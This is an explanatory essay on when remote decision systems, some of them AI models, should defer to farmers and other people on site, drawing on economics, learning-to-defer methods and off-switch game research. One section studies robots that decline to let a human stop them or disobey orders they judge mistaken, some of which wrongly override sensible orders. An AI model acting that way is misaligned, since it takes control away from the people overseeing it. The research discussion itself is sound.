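# When remote AI decision systems should defer to people on site

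## What remote systems miss and what it means to defer

A farm advice service texts maize growers when it is time to plant. Its software, a simple statistical model, estimates soil moisture from satellite images and combines the estimate with a rainfall forecast. For one field, it estimates that the soil is dry enough to sow and recommends planting on Thursday. The farmer knows that a drain in that field collapsed over the winter. The satellite can measure only the surface, which has dried to a crust, but the soil underneath is waterlogged and seed sown on Thursday would rot.

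The case is invented, but its elements are common. Farm services, relief agencies, railways, water companies and welfare offices all use remote systems. A remote system is software that recommends or decides about a place or a person using data collected or processed elsewhere. Some of these systems are machine-learning models, which derive their rules from past examples. Many are fixed formulas or rules written by an official. People on site are those who can observe the case directly, such as farmers, inspectors, caseworkers, emergency responders and residents. Local knowledge means the facts and skills these people have that are missing from the system's data.

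A remote system defers when it lets a person on site decide a case in its place. The practical problem is when it should do so. A service that never deferred would have the farmer sow in standing water, but always deferring would waste its forecast and its records from thousands of other fields.

### Four kinds of local knowledge

The collapsed drain is an unrecorded fact, meaning something that affects which decision is right but is not among the system's inputs. Once somebody notices the gap, designers may be able to fix it easily by adding a sensor or a question to the text message.

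Assumptions can also become outdated. Suppose the designers set up the planting model when farmers in the district grew a slow-maturing maize, and the farmers have since switched to a quick one. Every input may be accurate and the recommended date still wrong, because the formula describes a crop that nobody plants anymore. (A drought insurance scheme in Malawi failed because of a similar assumption, as the section on disaster relief describes.) Engineers use the term distribution shift when the cases a system meets differ from those its designers built it on. An outdated assumption can make the recommendations wrong for a whole district at once without making any single record look odd.

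Remote systems also miss events newer than their data. If a river destroys a bridge at six in the morning, a system that routes relief lorries using last week's map will still treat the bridge as passable. Anyone standing on the bank can see that it is gone, without any expertise.

People on site also have practical skill, which they can't always put into words. An experienced farmer can tell by walking across a field whether the ground will carry a tractor, but may be unable to say what they felt in the soil that led them to that judgment.

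These differences call for different remedies. Anyone on site can report a collapsed drain or a missing bridge in a sentence, so the system could ask for that fact and then make the decision itself. Asking works less well against a stale assumption. The farmer knows which maize is in the ground but has no reason to know what the model assumes, and the mismatch can last for years unless someone shows the assumption to people who could correct it. When people have a skill they cannot put into words, they cannot convey it in a reply, so the system can use that skill only by letting them decide.

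What people on site want is separate from what they know. The farmer might agree that a field is fit to sow and still refuse Thursday because the family needs every hand elsewhere that day, or might prefer a lower-yielding maize that keeps better in store. Interests can also affect what people report. A grower whose insurance pays out on a failed crop has a reason to report a flood. Preferences and interests may deserve weight in the decision for reasons of fairness or ownership, not because they make a prediction more accurate. The distinction also matters when reading the evidence, because a researcher who scores a farmer's refusal as a mistake has measured the wrong thing if the farmer was pursuing another goal.

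### Why a distant centre cannot simply collect it

The argument that local knowledge is hard to collect comes from a dispute over economic planning. In the 1930s the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner held that a planning board with enough information could direct an economy efficiently. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, answered that no board could have that information. He granted that a panel of well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but he distinguished this from "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". His everyday examples include a partly idle machine, a surplus stock that could cover an interruption in supply, and a shipper who makes a living from half-empty tramp steamers.

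Hayek argued that statistics lump together items that differ in location, quality and other particulars, and that a decision may depend on exactly those differences. A satellite pixel has the same defect, since one number covers both the wet and dry corners of a patch of ground. He concluded that planners must find some way to leave such decisions to the "man on the spot", but added that this man also needs outside information to fit his choice to everything else. In a market, prices convey that information. However, a farmer can't learn from prices whether it will rain next week, and could reasonably get that forecast from a remote system. Hayek's essay therefore supports combining the two sources at least as much as it supports leaving the farmer alone. It also distinguishes knowledge from preferences, at least in passing, when it describes resources as serving ends "whose relative importance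 only these individuals know".

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, wrote about knowledge that is hard to describe. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) begins with a cyclist who can keep a bicycle upright but cannot tell how, and who may hold an entirely wrong theory of it. Polanyi's explanation is that people attend to a whole by relying on details they are not attending to. If they turn their full attention to the details, the performance fails. Recognising a face works this way, and so does medical diagnosis, where a textbook's list of symptoms is useless until the student has learnt to apply it at the bedside.

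Polanyi's claim that people know things they cannot tell is weaker than it sounds. He accepts that motion studies can identify some of the movements in a skill and that teachers do pass skills on, but he argues that instruction leaves a gap which pupils have to bridge by their own effort. Tacit knowledge may therefore be possible to record, but its holder cannot hand it over on request, so a remote system cannot get it by asking.

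Designers may never be able to give a remote system all the background it needs, even leaving aside the skill that added inputs can't supply. In *Plans and Situated Actions*, Lucy Suchman (1985), an anthropologist at Xerox, recounts an exercise that the sociologist Harold Garfinkel set his students. They had to write down a short conversation and, beside it, everything the speakers had understood by it. The more precision he demanded, the longer the task grew, because each explanation brought in further things that needed explaining. The students eventually gave up and called it impossible. On this view, nobody could list all the background to a decision, however patient they were, because what counts as relevant depends on the situation.

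Suchman studied a large photocopier whose help program used fixed rules rather than machine learning. The program asked users about their originals and the copies they wanted, turned the answers into a plan, and displayed the plan one step at a time. It moved to the next step whenever it detected an effect such as a cover opening or a document arriving in a tray. It had "only a partial trace of the user's behavior", and its designers treated each detected action as a sign that the user had understood the instruction. The program could not have distinguished someone who opened the right cover for the wrong reason from someone who had understood the instruction.

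Suchman describes plans as resources that people use in thinking about what they do. She says plans are necessarily vague because nobody can foresee the circumstances. "Plant on Thursday", for example, leaves out "unless the field is under water" and countless other conditions, which the farmer has to supply.

The best-known defence of practical knowledge is Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998), a study of large state schemes that failed. Scott uses the Greek word *mētis* for the skill people acquire by responding to constantly changing surroundings. His most useful example here is the harbour pilot. A ship's captain navigates the open sea by general rules, then hands over control near a major port to a pilot who knows its currents, sandbars and unmarked reefs. Captains, harbourmasters and marine insurers all accept that the pilot's knowledge should prevail there, even though much of it would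 be useless in the next port. The custom is a good model for deferring because everyone knows in advance roughly where the captain's competence ends and who takes over.

Scott also shows that some local knowledge stands in for something instruments can measure. New England settlers learnt from Squanto, a Native American adviser, to plant maize when the oak leaves reached the size of a squirrel's ear. A botanist or a remote system could use soil temperature instead.

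Researchers now disagree about how much further that substitution can go. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that advanced AI weakens Hayek's case because it turns tacit local know-how into data that a headquarters can copy, and lets the headquarters process far more of that data. In their model of a café chain, central direction multiplies the value of a local manager's effort by a factor λ, and a manager working alone keeps a share α of that value. If the manager's knowledge cannot be transferred, the chain as a whole does better when managers own the cafés. Once it can be transferred, central ownership is guaranteed to do better if λ > 1 + 3α. These results concern ownership and the incentive to invest effort, so they do not show which party would decide a given case more accurately.

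Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that headquarters have tacit knowledge too, for instance in marketing and supply chains, while franchise manuals already spell out many local decisions. AI could bring that central knowledge to local sites and give one restaurant owner the forecasting ability of a large chain. Both arguments depend on recorded information. Shop tills log every sale, so a distant office can learn who likes which ice cream, but there was no such record of the drain.

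### People on site miss things too

People enjoy telling stories in which local wisdom defeats the experts, which is a reason for caution. In *The Aestheticising Vice*, a review of Scott's book, Seabright observes that people hardly ever want a story to end with textbook knowledge winning, and that they forget this bias as soon as a child falls ill or they have to board an aeroplane. Scott tells of Mat Isa, an elderly Malaysian villager who saved a mango tree from red ants by breeding black ants in dried palm fronds, but concedes that Mat Isa would surely have used a cheap pesticide had one been on sale. Scott also writes that practical knowledge is unevenly spread and that those who have it sometimes guard it.

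A stronger objection is that people with long experience can still fail to notice something they see every day. Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein (2014), in *Learning Through Noticing*, studied seaweed farmers in the Nusa Penida district of Indonesia, who tie cuttings called pods to lines in shallow water. The 489 farmers surveyed had grown seaweed for about 18 years on average. Nearly all could state the distance between their lines, but 86% could not say how large their pods were, and 87% would not guess at the best size.

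The researchers then ran trials on the plots of 117 farmers. The farmers' spacing was close to the best they could do. The better distance for 80% of those in the spacing test was 15 centimetres, which most already used. Their pod sizes were much further from the best. The typical estimated gain in income from settling on the best size was 7% among farmers who tested only sizes they already cut, and 38% among those who tested a wider range. Both figures are rough because they assume that seaweed prices would hold if yields rose.

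Hanna and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which noticing each feature of the work takes effort. A farmer who believes that pod size hardly matters does not track it. He cuts pods of many sizes and cannot recall which did well, so he never sees the evidence that would correct him, however long he farms. The trials supported the model. Farmers who had watched the planting and weighing on their own plots did not measurably change their pod sizes until the researchers gave each of them a table of yields by size. Their average pod size, initially 106 grams, then rose by about 7 grams relative to that of other farmers. That estimate is statistically weak, though the contrast with the period before the tables is firmer.

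The missing information came from people weighing pods on the farmers' own plots, and no distant model could have supplied it, so the study doesn't favor remote systems as such. It does weaken the case for deferring to a person on everything, because the same farmer deserved to be trusted on spacing but needed help with pod size. The survey also suggests an easy check, which is to ask people to describe their own practice, since the farmers needed help with the part they could not describe.

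### A scale for dividing authority

Several arrangements lie between a system that does everything and a farmer left alone, and people often confuse them. The table orders them by how much of the decision in a single case stays with the remote system, from most to least.

| Arrangement | What the remote system does | Who settles the case | The waterlogged field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation | Decides and acts | The system | A driverless planter sows on Thursday and nobody on site can stop it |
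| Asking | Requests a fact, then decides | The system, using the answer | The farmer reports standing water and the system postpones sowing |
| Override | Decides, unless a person steps in | The system by default | The system books the planter and the farmer cancels it |
| Advice | Recommends | The person on site | The farmer reads the message and waits |
| Deferring | Passes the case to a person | The person on site | The service tells the farmer that the choice of date is theirs |
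| Abstaining | Gives no answer | Nobody, unless someone takes the case up | No message arrives, and the farmer may not know why |

"Override" can also mean a single act, when a person replaces the system's output with a different decision. A farmer who receives advice to sow but waits has overridden it. Abstaining comes last because the system drops the case without giving it to anyone. It becomes deferring only if a person is there to take over. A single service can combine several of these arrangements, for example by automating decisions for most fields and deferring on a few. Whether that improves its decisions depends on the formal conditions in the next section.

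The arrangements also differ in who has to notice the problem. Under override and advice, the person on site does. To ask, defer or abstain selectively, the system must recognise which cases it can't handle, but an unrecorded fact may leave no trace in its data. A service can defer on a planting date days ahead, but a system already running a pump or a train has to hand back control, passing an active decision to a named person who has the authority, time and information to make it.

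Engineers have finer scales than this. One by Sheridan and Verplank has ten levels. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four stages that a designer can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The planting service automates the first two and part of the third, since it recommends a day but leaves the final choice and the sowing to the farmer. The paper also warns that automation changes people's work as well as reducing it. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study operators of complex systems, agree with other critics that such models may describe real operators poorly. The six arrangements in the table may have the same weakness, because they describe formal authority. For example, a caseworker who has the authority to override a decision but no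 time to read the file is in practice working under full automation.

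## The formal conditions under which deferring improves decisions

The planting service can choose the sowing day for each field itself or leave the choice to the farmer. Decision theorists compare such options by their expected loss, the average cost of the mistakes each would lead to. Suppose sowing on a bad day wastes $100 of seed and labour. If the service has a 30% chance of picking a bad day for this field and the farmer has a 15% chance, their expected losses are $30 and $15. If contacting the farmer costs $5, including their time, deferring costs $20 in all, which is less than $30, so the service should defer.

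The general rule is to defer on a case when:

person's expected loss + cost of consulting < system's expected loss

The rule applies to one case at a time, so a farmer who does worse than the system across the district may still be the better choice for one field. Deferring to an excellent farmer doesn't help on a field where the system does better. The hard part is working out the two losses, because the system can calculate them only from its own inputs, which may not reflect unrecorded facts.

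### Chow's rule and learning to defer

C. K. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) gives the oldest version of the rule, for pattern-recognition machines that can reject a case instead of answering. It does not model the person who might handle the rejected case. Suppose a wrong answer carries a loss of 1 and a rejection carries a fixed loss of c. With confidence p in its best answer, the machine has an expected loss of 1 − p from answering and c from rejecting, so it should answer only when p is at least 1 − c. For example, if a rejection is a fifth as bad as an error, the machine should answer when its confidence is at least 80%.

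Chow's rule is a rule for abstaining. Its constant c stands for whatever happens to a case after the machine drops it, and is the same for every case. That is reasonable if the people who take the rejected cases are about equally good at all of them, but often they are not. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a skin cancer model that is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment. Chow's rule would send those cases to a doctor. But the model should answer despite its uncertainty if the doctor is even worse at them, and it should hand over cases the doctor is unusually good at, even when it is fairly confident.

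Madras and colleagues call their alternative learning to defer. They train a machine-learning model on past cases for which the right answer, the model's answer and the person's answer are all available. For each case i, let Yᵢ be the right answer, either 0 or 1. Let Mᵢ be the probability that the model assigns to the answer 1, using only its own data Xᵢ. Let Dᵢ be the person's probability for the same answer, which can also draw on facts Zᵢ that the model lacks. A switch sᵢ equals 0 if the model keeps the case and 1 if it defers. Training then minimises:

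L = −Σᵢ [(1 − sᵢ) ℓ(Yᵢ, Mᵢ) + sᵢ ℓ(Yᵢ, Dᵢ)]

The symbol ℓ stands for the logarithm of the probability that the model or the person gave to the right answer. It is zero when that probability is one and falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. The minus sign turns it into a loss. Because of the switch, only the model's loss counts on the cases it keeps, and only the person's loss counts on the cases it passes on. Training adjusts M and s but not D, because the designers do not control the person.

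Madras and colleagues prove that if the person's loss is the same on every case, their deferral objective becomes equivalent to one with a fixed penalty for each rejection, so Chow's rule is a special case. They also point out that if a doctor is biased against one group of patients, a less biased model should defer less often on that group.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, write the objective in terms of plain errors, which makes the best policy easier to see. A classifier h gives an answer h(x) from the system's data x, and a second function r decides who answers, with r(x) = 1 meaning that the system defers. The right answer is y and the person's answer is m. The quantity to minimise is:

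L(h, r) = E[ 1{h(x) ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 0} + 1{m ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 1} ]

E is the average over all cases, and 1{…} equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The first term counts the system's errors on the cases it keeps, and the second counts the person's errors on the rest. Mozannar and Sontag prove that the best policy defers exactly when, given x, the person is at least as likely to be right as the system's best answer. If each consultation carries a penalty c(x), the person's probability of being right must exceed the system's by at least c(x), which is the basic rule again.

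No computer can minimise this count of errors directly in reasonable time, so Mozannar and Sontag train on a smoother substitute that treats "defer" as another possible answer. They also argue for training the classifier and the deferral rule together. In their toy example, the person is perfect on the larger of two groups of cases, and the classifier can only draw a straight line between answers. A line fitted to all the cases would probably suit neither group, but one fitted only to the smaller group works well there, and the person can handle the rest. The model that helps a farmer most might therefore perform worse when tested alone.

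Most of these methods assume a fixed pool of experts who are always available, but a farmer in the middle of harvest may not answer the phone. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) allows experts to come and go and their accuracy to change over time, for instance through fatigue. The system receives feedback only on whether the choice it made was right. The paper proves, under some technical assumptions, that the system's average shortfall against the best policy of the same type shrinks towards zero as cases accumulate. A service that makes one planting decision per field each year would accumulate cases slowly.

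### A thousand fields

A hypothetical district with 1,000 fields shows how much these policies can improve decisions. Of the fields, 900 are ordinary and 100 are odd because of something unrecorded, such as a collapsed drain. The system picks a good planting date for 95% of the ordinary fields but only 40% of the odd ones. The farmers pick a good date for 80% of each kind.

| Policy | Good dates on 900 ordinary fields | Good dates on 100 odd fields | Overall |
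|---|---|---|---|
| Never defer | 855 | 40 | 89.5% |
| Always defer | 720 | 80 | 80.0% |
| Defer on exactly the odd fields | 855 | 80 | 93.5% |
| Defer on fields that farmers flag | 848.25 | 68 | 91.6% |

If nothing in the system's data distinguishes the odd fields from the rest of the 1,000, its expected accuracy on any field is 89.5% and the farmer's is 80%, so the best rule that Mozannar and Sontag derive would never defer. The system could state 89.5% confidence for every field and be perfectly calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches the share of cases it gets right, but this would not help the farmer with the blocked drain. The service can improve from 89.5% towards 93.5% only if a faint signal in its own data, or a report from someone who has seen the ground, separates the odd fields from the others.

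The last row of the table uses reports from farmers, who decide every field they flag. They flag 70% of the odd fields, or 70 fields, and get 56 right, where the system would have got 28. They also mistakenly flag 5% of the ordinary fields, or 45 fields, and get 36 right, where the system would have got 42.75. Deferring gains 28 correct decisions on the odd fields and loses 6.75 on the ordinary ones, a net gain of 21.25. That brings the total to 916.25, or 91.6%.

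Every 1% of ordinary fields that farmers wrongly flag means 1.35 fewer good decisions, so wrongly flagging about 21% of them cancels the whole gain of 28. To avoid a net loss, farmers must be at least 3.4 times as likely to flag an odd field as an ordinary one. Most of their flags can still be wrong, because handing over an odd field gains 40 percentage points, while handing over an ordinary one loses 15. At the break-even point, only 27% of the flagged fields are odd.

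The cost of consulting people reduces the benefit of deferring to them. In the example, farmers make the decision for 115 fields, which yields 21.25 more good decisions. Deferring is therefore worthwhile only if each handover costs less than about 18% of what a bad planting date costs. A text message would easily cost less than that, but a visit from an agronomist might not.

### Broken legs

The American psychologist Paul Meehl described the best-known case of an unrecorded fact in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). A formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but the family doctor then reports that the professor has just broken a leg. Any sensible person would then set the formula aside. Its designer had no reason to include fractures, since hardly anyone in the data would have had one.

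Meehl did not think this justified overruling formulas freely. A broken leg is an objective fact that anyone can check, and everyone agrees on how it will affect a person's plans for the evening. The impressions that lead a clinician to set a formula aside usually lack both properties. In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust wrote that clinicians free to depart from a formula found too many exceptions, so their mistaken changes outnumbered their good ones. These clinicians correspond to farmers in the district of 1,000 fields whose false flags had passed 21%.

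The rarer broken legs are, the smaller the share of ordinary cases people can wrongly flag before deferring to them does harm. Suppose that only 10 of the 1,000 fields are odd and everything else stays the same. Farmers who flag 70% of the odd fields now catch seven, which adds 2.8 good decisions, but flagging 1.9% of the 990 ordinary fields would cancel that gain. When a service fixes its most common blind spots, say by adding a question about drains, the remaining odd fields become rarer. Flagging that used to help may then do harm, even though the farmers are as good at it as before. The same skill could also help with one system but not another, though experiments are needed to measure how well real people flag.

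Meehl's two properties also suggest that the service could let a farmer take over only when the farmer gives a reason that somebody else could check, such as standing water shown in a photograph. This rule would exclude some sound judgement that experienced farmers cannot put into words, but it would also give the service a fact that it might be able to use itself.

### Why asking can beat deferring

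When a system defers, the information it holds goes unused. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) shows how much accuracy this can lose, using an example with two yes-or-no facts and four possible answers. Applied to planting, the system has an accurate forecast of whether the coming week will be wet, and the farmer knows whether the drain works. Each of the four combinations calls for a different plan, and all four are equally likely. The forecast rules out two of the plans, so the system guesses between the other two and is right half the time. The farmer, who knows only about the drain, is also right half the time. No rule for choosing which of them decides can do better than 50%. If the system asks about the drain and combines the answer with its forecast, it is right every time.

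Pugnana and colleagues turn this into a method called learning to ask. They train one model on the system's own data and a second, enriched model that also receives what the expert says. The system should ask when the first model's expected loss exceeds the enriched model's by more than a threshold, which is higher if the expert has time for only a few questions. Unlike deferring, this comparison doesn't include the person's own accuracy as a decision-maker, so a farmer who is poor at choosing dates can still be worth asking about a drain if they report on it reliably.

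The benefit of asking depends on what the person can tell the system. Pugnana and colleagues tested the method on about 4,400 chest X-rays, each checked for four conditions by at least three physicians. When the simulated expert gave only a verdict of healthy or not, asking did no better than deferring. When the expert gave a probability for each condition, asking was up to about five percentage points more accurate than deferring, with the largest gain when the system consulted the expert on 90% of cases. Part of that gain may come from pooling several physicians' opinions, because each probability was the share of physicians who had reported the condition, while the verdict was a single simulated opinion.

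False reports can also do more harm when the system asks farmers for the hidden fact than when it defers to them. Suppose that, in the 1,000-field example, the system handles an odd field as well as an ordinary one once a farmer reports the hidden fact. If it can identify and ignore the 45 false reports, it gets 93.4% of the fields right, almost as many as perfect deferring. If it acts on them, and each one misleads it as badly as a hidden fact would, it gets only 90.9% right, which is worse than letting the farmers decide the fields they flag. This is because a farmer who wrongly thinks a field is odd may still choose a good date for it, but the system would base its whole plan on the mistake.

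Some expert errors are predictable enough to remove. In *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) consider an expert whose estimates rise and fall with the true value but are always too high. If a farmer always estimates soil moisture at ten points above its true value, the answer looks useless until the system subtracts ten. Their system learns a correction for each expert, which can vary with how far the expert's answer is from the system's own prediction. Early corrections are poor, so a good expert can look not worth consulting. If the system then stops consulting that expert, it never collects the answers it needs to improve the correction. The method therefore adds a bonus for consulting experts whose corrected answers might still prove good.

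The method had a lower combined cost of errors and fees than seven methods that use experts' answers unchanged, on each of four data streams, one synthetic and three based on weather or climate records. On the Jena weather data, its average cost was 3.73, against 4.02 for the best alternative. The experts in these tests were simulated sensors and forecasting models. People may be harder to correct, because a farmer who learns that the service always subtracts ten from their answers can start adding ten. The method also requires the true outcome after every decision, which for a crop can take a season.

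The system can also send information to a person who then makes the decision. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, by Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), treats choosing who decides and what to tell them as a single problem. Information is worth buying for an expert when it is expected to reduce that expert's loss by more than its fee. It can also change which expert is best. An agronomist might decide better than a farmer when neither has a forecast, but the farmer with a forecast might decide better than either of them without one. A service that picked the agronomist before considering what information to send could miss the best arrangement.

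More information does not always help the person who receives it. *Should I Stay or Should I Show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that decide when to show advice to a person who always has the final say. The value of showing it is the person's expected loss without the advice minus their expected loss with it, and this can be negative. When people sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent ones, their accuracy was about 79% without advice and 76% when everyone saw a model's prediction. Showing the prediction only where the paper's method expected it to help, on at most 30% of emails, raised accuracy to about 81%. Showing it on the emails where the model was least certain never beat showing nothing, because uncertainty measures how hard a case is, not whether advice would improve the decision.

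Those figures came from combining decisions that earlier studies had collected. Giacchetta and colleagues then ran two live studies with 545 people, comparing advice that the system chose to show with advice that people requested themselves. When recognising noisy images, people were right 80% of the time when the system chose and 77% when they chose. On the email task, accuracy did not differ significantly (82% and 83%). People followed the email advice 85% of the time when they had not asked for it and 96% when they had. A planting service that sends unrequested advice could therefore lose some of its benefit even if it picks the right fields.

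### When the person on site wants something else

So far the farmer and the service have wanted the same result. The case for asking the farmer is weaker when their interests differ, for example when farmers share a canal and each wants more water than is best for the district.

Wouter Dessein, an economist, compared asking with delegating in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002), using Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's model of strategic communication. A small example illustrates the main result. A water office must decide how much to release to a farm. The right amount for the district is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 30 units, and only the farmer knows it. The farmer always wants 5 units more than the right amount. The office's loss is the square of the difference between what the farm gets and the right amount.

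If the office delegates, the farmer takes 5 units too many every time, for a loss of 25. If it ignores the farmer and releases 15 units, the average loss is 75. If the office asks the farmer for the right amount and believes the answer, the farmer will add 5. The office would learn to subtract 5, and the farmer would then add more. The most the farmer can credibly convey is whether the right amount is below or above 5. The office then releases 2.5 or 17.5 units, the middle of each range. When the right amount is exactly 5, the farmer would like 10, and both releases miss that by 7.5, so the farmer gains nothing by switching reports. Because the reports are so coarse, the average loss from asking is 43.75, much worse than delegating.

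If the farmer wants 8 extra units instead of 5, no report is credible, but delegating still beats ignoring the farmer, with an expected loss of 64 rather than 75. The office should keep the decision only when the farmer wants more than about 8.7 extra units. Dessein concludes that, in general, delegating beats asking as long as the conflict of interest is small compared with the office's uncertainty. He also finds that keeping a veto usually makes the office worse off, unless the conflict is extreme.

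This reverses the advice from the two-fact example because Pugnana and colleagues assume an expert who reports truthfully, while Dessein assumes one who reports strategically to an office that can neither check the report nor commit in advance to how it will respond. A water meter or a photograph of the drain would let the service check the farmer's answer, which would restore much of the case for asking. Where a service cannot check, it has to estimate how far the farmer's interests differ from its own, and that may be harder than estimating how often the farmer is right.

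Delegation can also affect whether local knowledge exists. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), distinguish the formal right to decide from real authority, or effective control over decisions. If a head office has the right to decide but knows nothing about a case, it will approve whatever an informed subordinate proposes, provided their interests are close enough, and so the subordinate has the real authority.

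In their model the office finds out which option it prefers with probability E, and that option is worth B to it. The person on site finds out which option they prefer with probability e. The person's favourite is worth αB to the office on average, so α measures how well their interests agree, with α = 1 for full agreement. If the office keeps the right to decide, its expected benefit before the cost of gathering information is:

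EB + (1 − E)eαB

It uses its own choice when it is informed and otherwise accepts the person's proposal. If it gives the right away, its expected benefit is:

eαB + (1 − e)EB

Subtracting the first expression from the second leaves −eE(1 − α)B. If both sides put in the same effort as before, the office loses by delegating, and it does so exactly when both are informed and disagree.

Delegating can still improve decisions because it affects how much effort people on site make. When the office keeps the decision, their findings matter only if the office has learnt nothing, so they have little reason to go and look if the office is well informed. Giving them the decision raises e. As a remote service becomes better informed, farmers may stop walking their fields before replying to it, since their replies seldom change anything. In the records, local reports would then appear to add little, and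 the designers might conclude that local knowledge was never very useful.

### Letting a person stop the machine

The AI safety paper *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that chooses whether to leave a person in control. The robot is considering an action worth U to the human, and it tries to maximise that value but is uncertain what it is. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

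Suppose a system is about to open a sluice gate. Opening it has a 90% chance of being worth 10 and a 10% chance of being worth −50 because somebody is working downstream. Acting at once has an expected value of 9 − 5 = 4. If the system waits for a human who always makes the right call, the gate opens only when nobody is downstream, so waiting has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 = 9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than acting when the human is rational, and that it is strictly better whenever the system thinks the action could be either good or bad.

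Human error weakens the result. If the person at the gate makes the right call with probability q, waiting is worth 9q − 5(1 − q), which exceeds 4 only when q is above about 64%. If the system were certain that opening the gate was worth 10, even a small chance of a mistaken stop would make waiting worse than acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find the same trade-off in a model where people err less often when more is at stake. The robot has more reason to wait when it is uncertain and when the human is reliable. Their example of an unreliable human is a toddler riding to preschool in a driverless car, which should not offer the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the danger as a robot that is too certain about what an irrational human wants.

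A remote system can be too certain because its data leave something out. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines this problem using a model in which a human who knows what they want gives a robot orders but may order the wrong thing. The robot infers the human's preferences from past orders and can disobey when an order looks like a slip. Such a robot does better than one that always obeys if its model is accurate and the human is imperfect, but if the human never errs, the best robot always obeys.

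The result changes when the robot lacks data on some of the features that make an action good or bad. In simulations, robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have, and some did worse than robots that obeyed every order. Such a robot treats a sensible order as a mistake because it has no data on the reason for it. For example, a service with no data on drains would treat a farmer's refusal to sow as a mistake. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than robots that obeyed every order, so Milli and colleagues recommend giving the robot too many features rather than too few.

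They also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys every order during a trial period and records whether its own model could explain each order considered separately. With the inference method they use, a robot whose features are complete should nearly always find some set of preferences under which a single order makes sense. If it often cannot, it is probably missing something and should go on obeying. In the simulations, robots with this test and a trial period of ten orders did better than those without it when features were missing, and equally well when none were. A planting service could do something similar by counting the refusals that no goal in its model would explain. The simulated humans knew what they wanted and made random errors, so real farmers would be a harder test.

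In both of these models the human knows everything that matters about the action. With a remote system, each side usually knows something that the other does not. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) model this case in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, assuming that the human is perfectly rational, shares the machine's goals and can be consulted without any loss. They prove that if one side knows everything relevant that the other knows, that side can safely make all the decisions. When each has private information, the best policy may be for the machine to defer to the human in some cases and act alone in others, even though the human is perfectly rational.

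Their example is a program that deletes files. The user's computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the user knows which. The deletion code is written for one of the two, and only the program can detect which. All four combinations are equally likely. Code that matches the system scores 3 on the old one and 5 on the new one. New code crashes an old system, which scores −5, and old code fails harmlessly on a new system, which scores −1. If the program always waits for approval, the user cannot tell which code is waiting. The user's best policy is then to refuse on an old system and approve on a new one, which scores 1 on average. A better policy is for the program to run old code at once and wait only when it has new code. The user then knows that a request for approval means new code, and the average rises to 1.75.

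Garber and colleagues prove that giving the human more information, or the machine less, can make the best policy wait less often. Limited communication between the two can have the same effect, although it never lowers the best result they can achieve together. If one side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can make all the decisions. In the file example, a program that could ask which operating system was running would raise its average payoff from 1.75 to 2. The whole gain comes from the cases with old code, where knowing the answer adds 0.5 each time. If asking itself lowers the payoff, the program should ask only when the reduction is less than 0.5.

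## Tests of whether a system can tell that it is out of its depth

The rules in the previous section all require an estimate of how likely the system is to be wrong about the current case. Most methods for estimating this use only the data the system already has, but a few add outside information, such as harvest results or soil probe readings.

### Confidence and calibration

Most machine-learning models attach a confidence score to each answer. The simplest test, as in Chow's rule, is whether that score falls below a cut-off. This works only if the system is well calibrated. To check, engineers take cases with known answers, group them by confidence, and compare each group's average confidence with its share of right answers. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by group size. *Tree crop mapping of South America reveals links to deforestation and conservation* (2026)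 reports an expected calibration error of 8.1% for one machine-learning map, measured against independent labels.

A cut-off catches cases that were already hard in the training data, such as two crops that look alike from above. To check the cut-off, developers need labelled cases from the places and seasons where the system will work, but they often have labels only from elsewhere.

Kolluru, Shinde and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability and operational reliability of a Prithvi crop classification foundation model*, tested the released crop-mapping version of Prithvi-EO-2.0, a machine-learning model from NASA and IBM. This version learnt from about 5,000 samples of American satellite imagery. It takes three images of an area from different dates and sorts each pixel into one of 13 classes, such as corn, winter wheat or forest. They ran it unchanged on 37 areas in 12 countries and compared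 the results with established regional maps. Average accuracy was 65% in the United States, 55% in South America, 46% in Canada and 40% in Europe.

They then separated distance from timing. At eight sites they ran the model twice for the same place and year, once on images from the local growing season and once on images from outside it. Accuracy fell at all eight. The table gives four of them, with the growing-season figure first and the off-season figure second. (Entropy, in the last column, is a measure of uncertainty that the next subsection explains.)

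| Site | Accuracy | Average confidence | Calibration error | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kearney, Nebraska | 84%, 36% | 85%, 76% | 0.4%, 40% | 0.48, 0.76 |
| Urbana, Illinois | 76%, 10% | 78%, 57% | 3%, 46% | 0.68, 1.24 |
| Giurgiu, Romania | 43%, 19% | 62%, 61% | 19%, 42% | 1.10, 1.17 |
| Thizy, France | 56%, 53% | 59%, 56% | 3%, 3% | 1.14, 1.32 |

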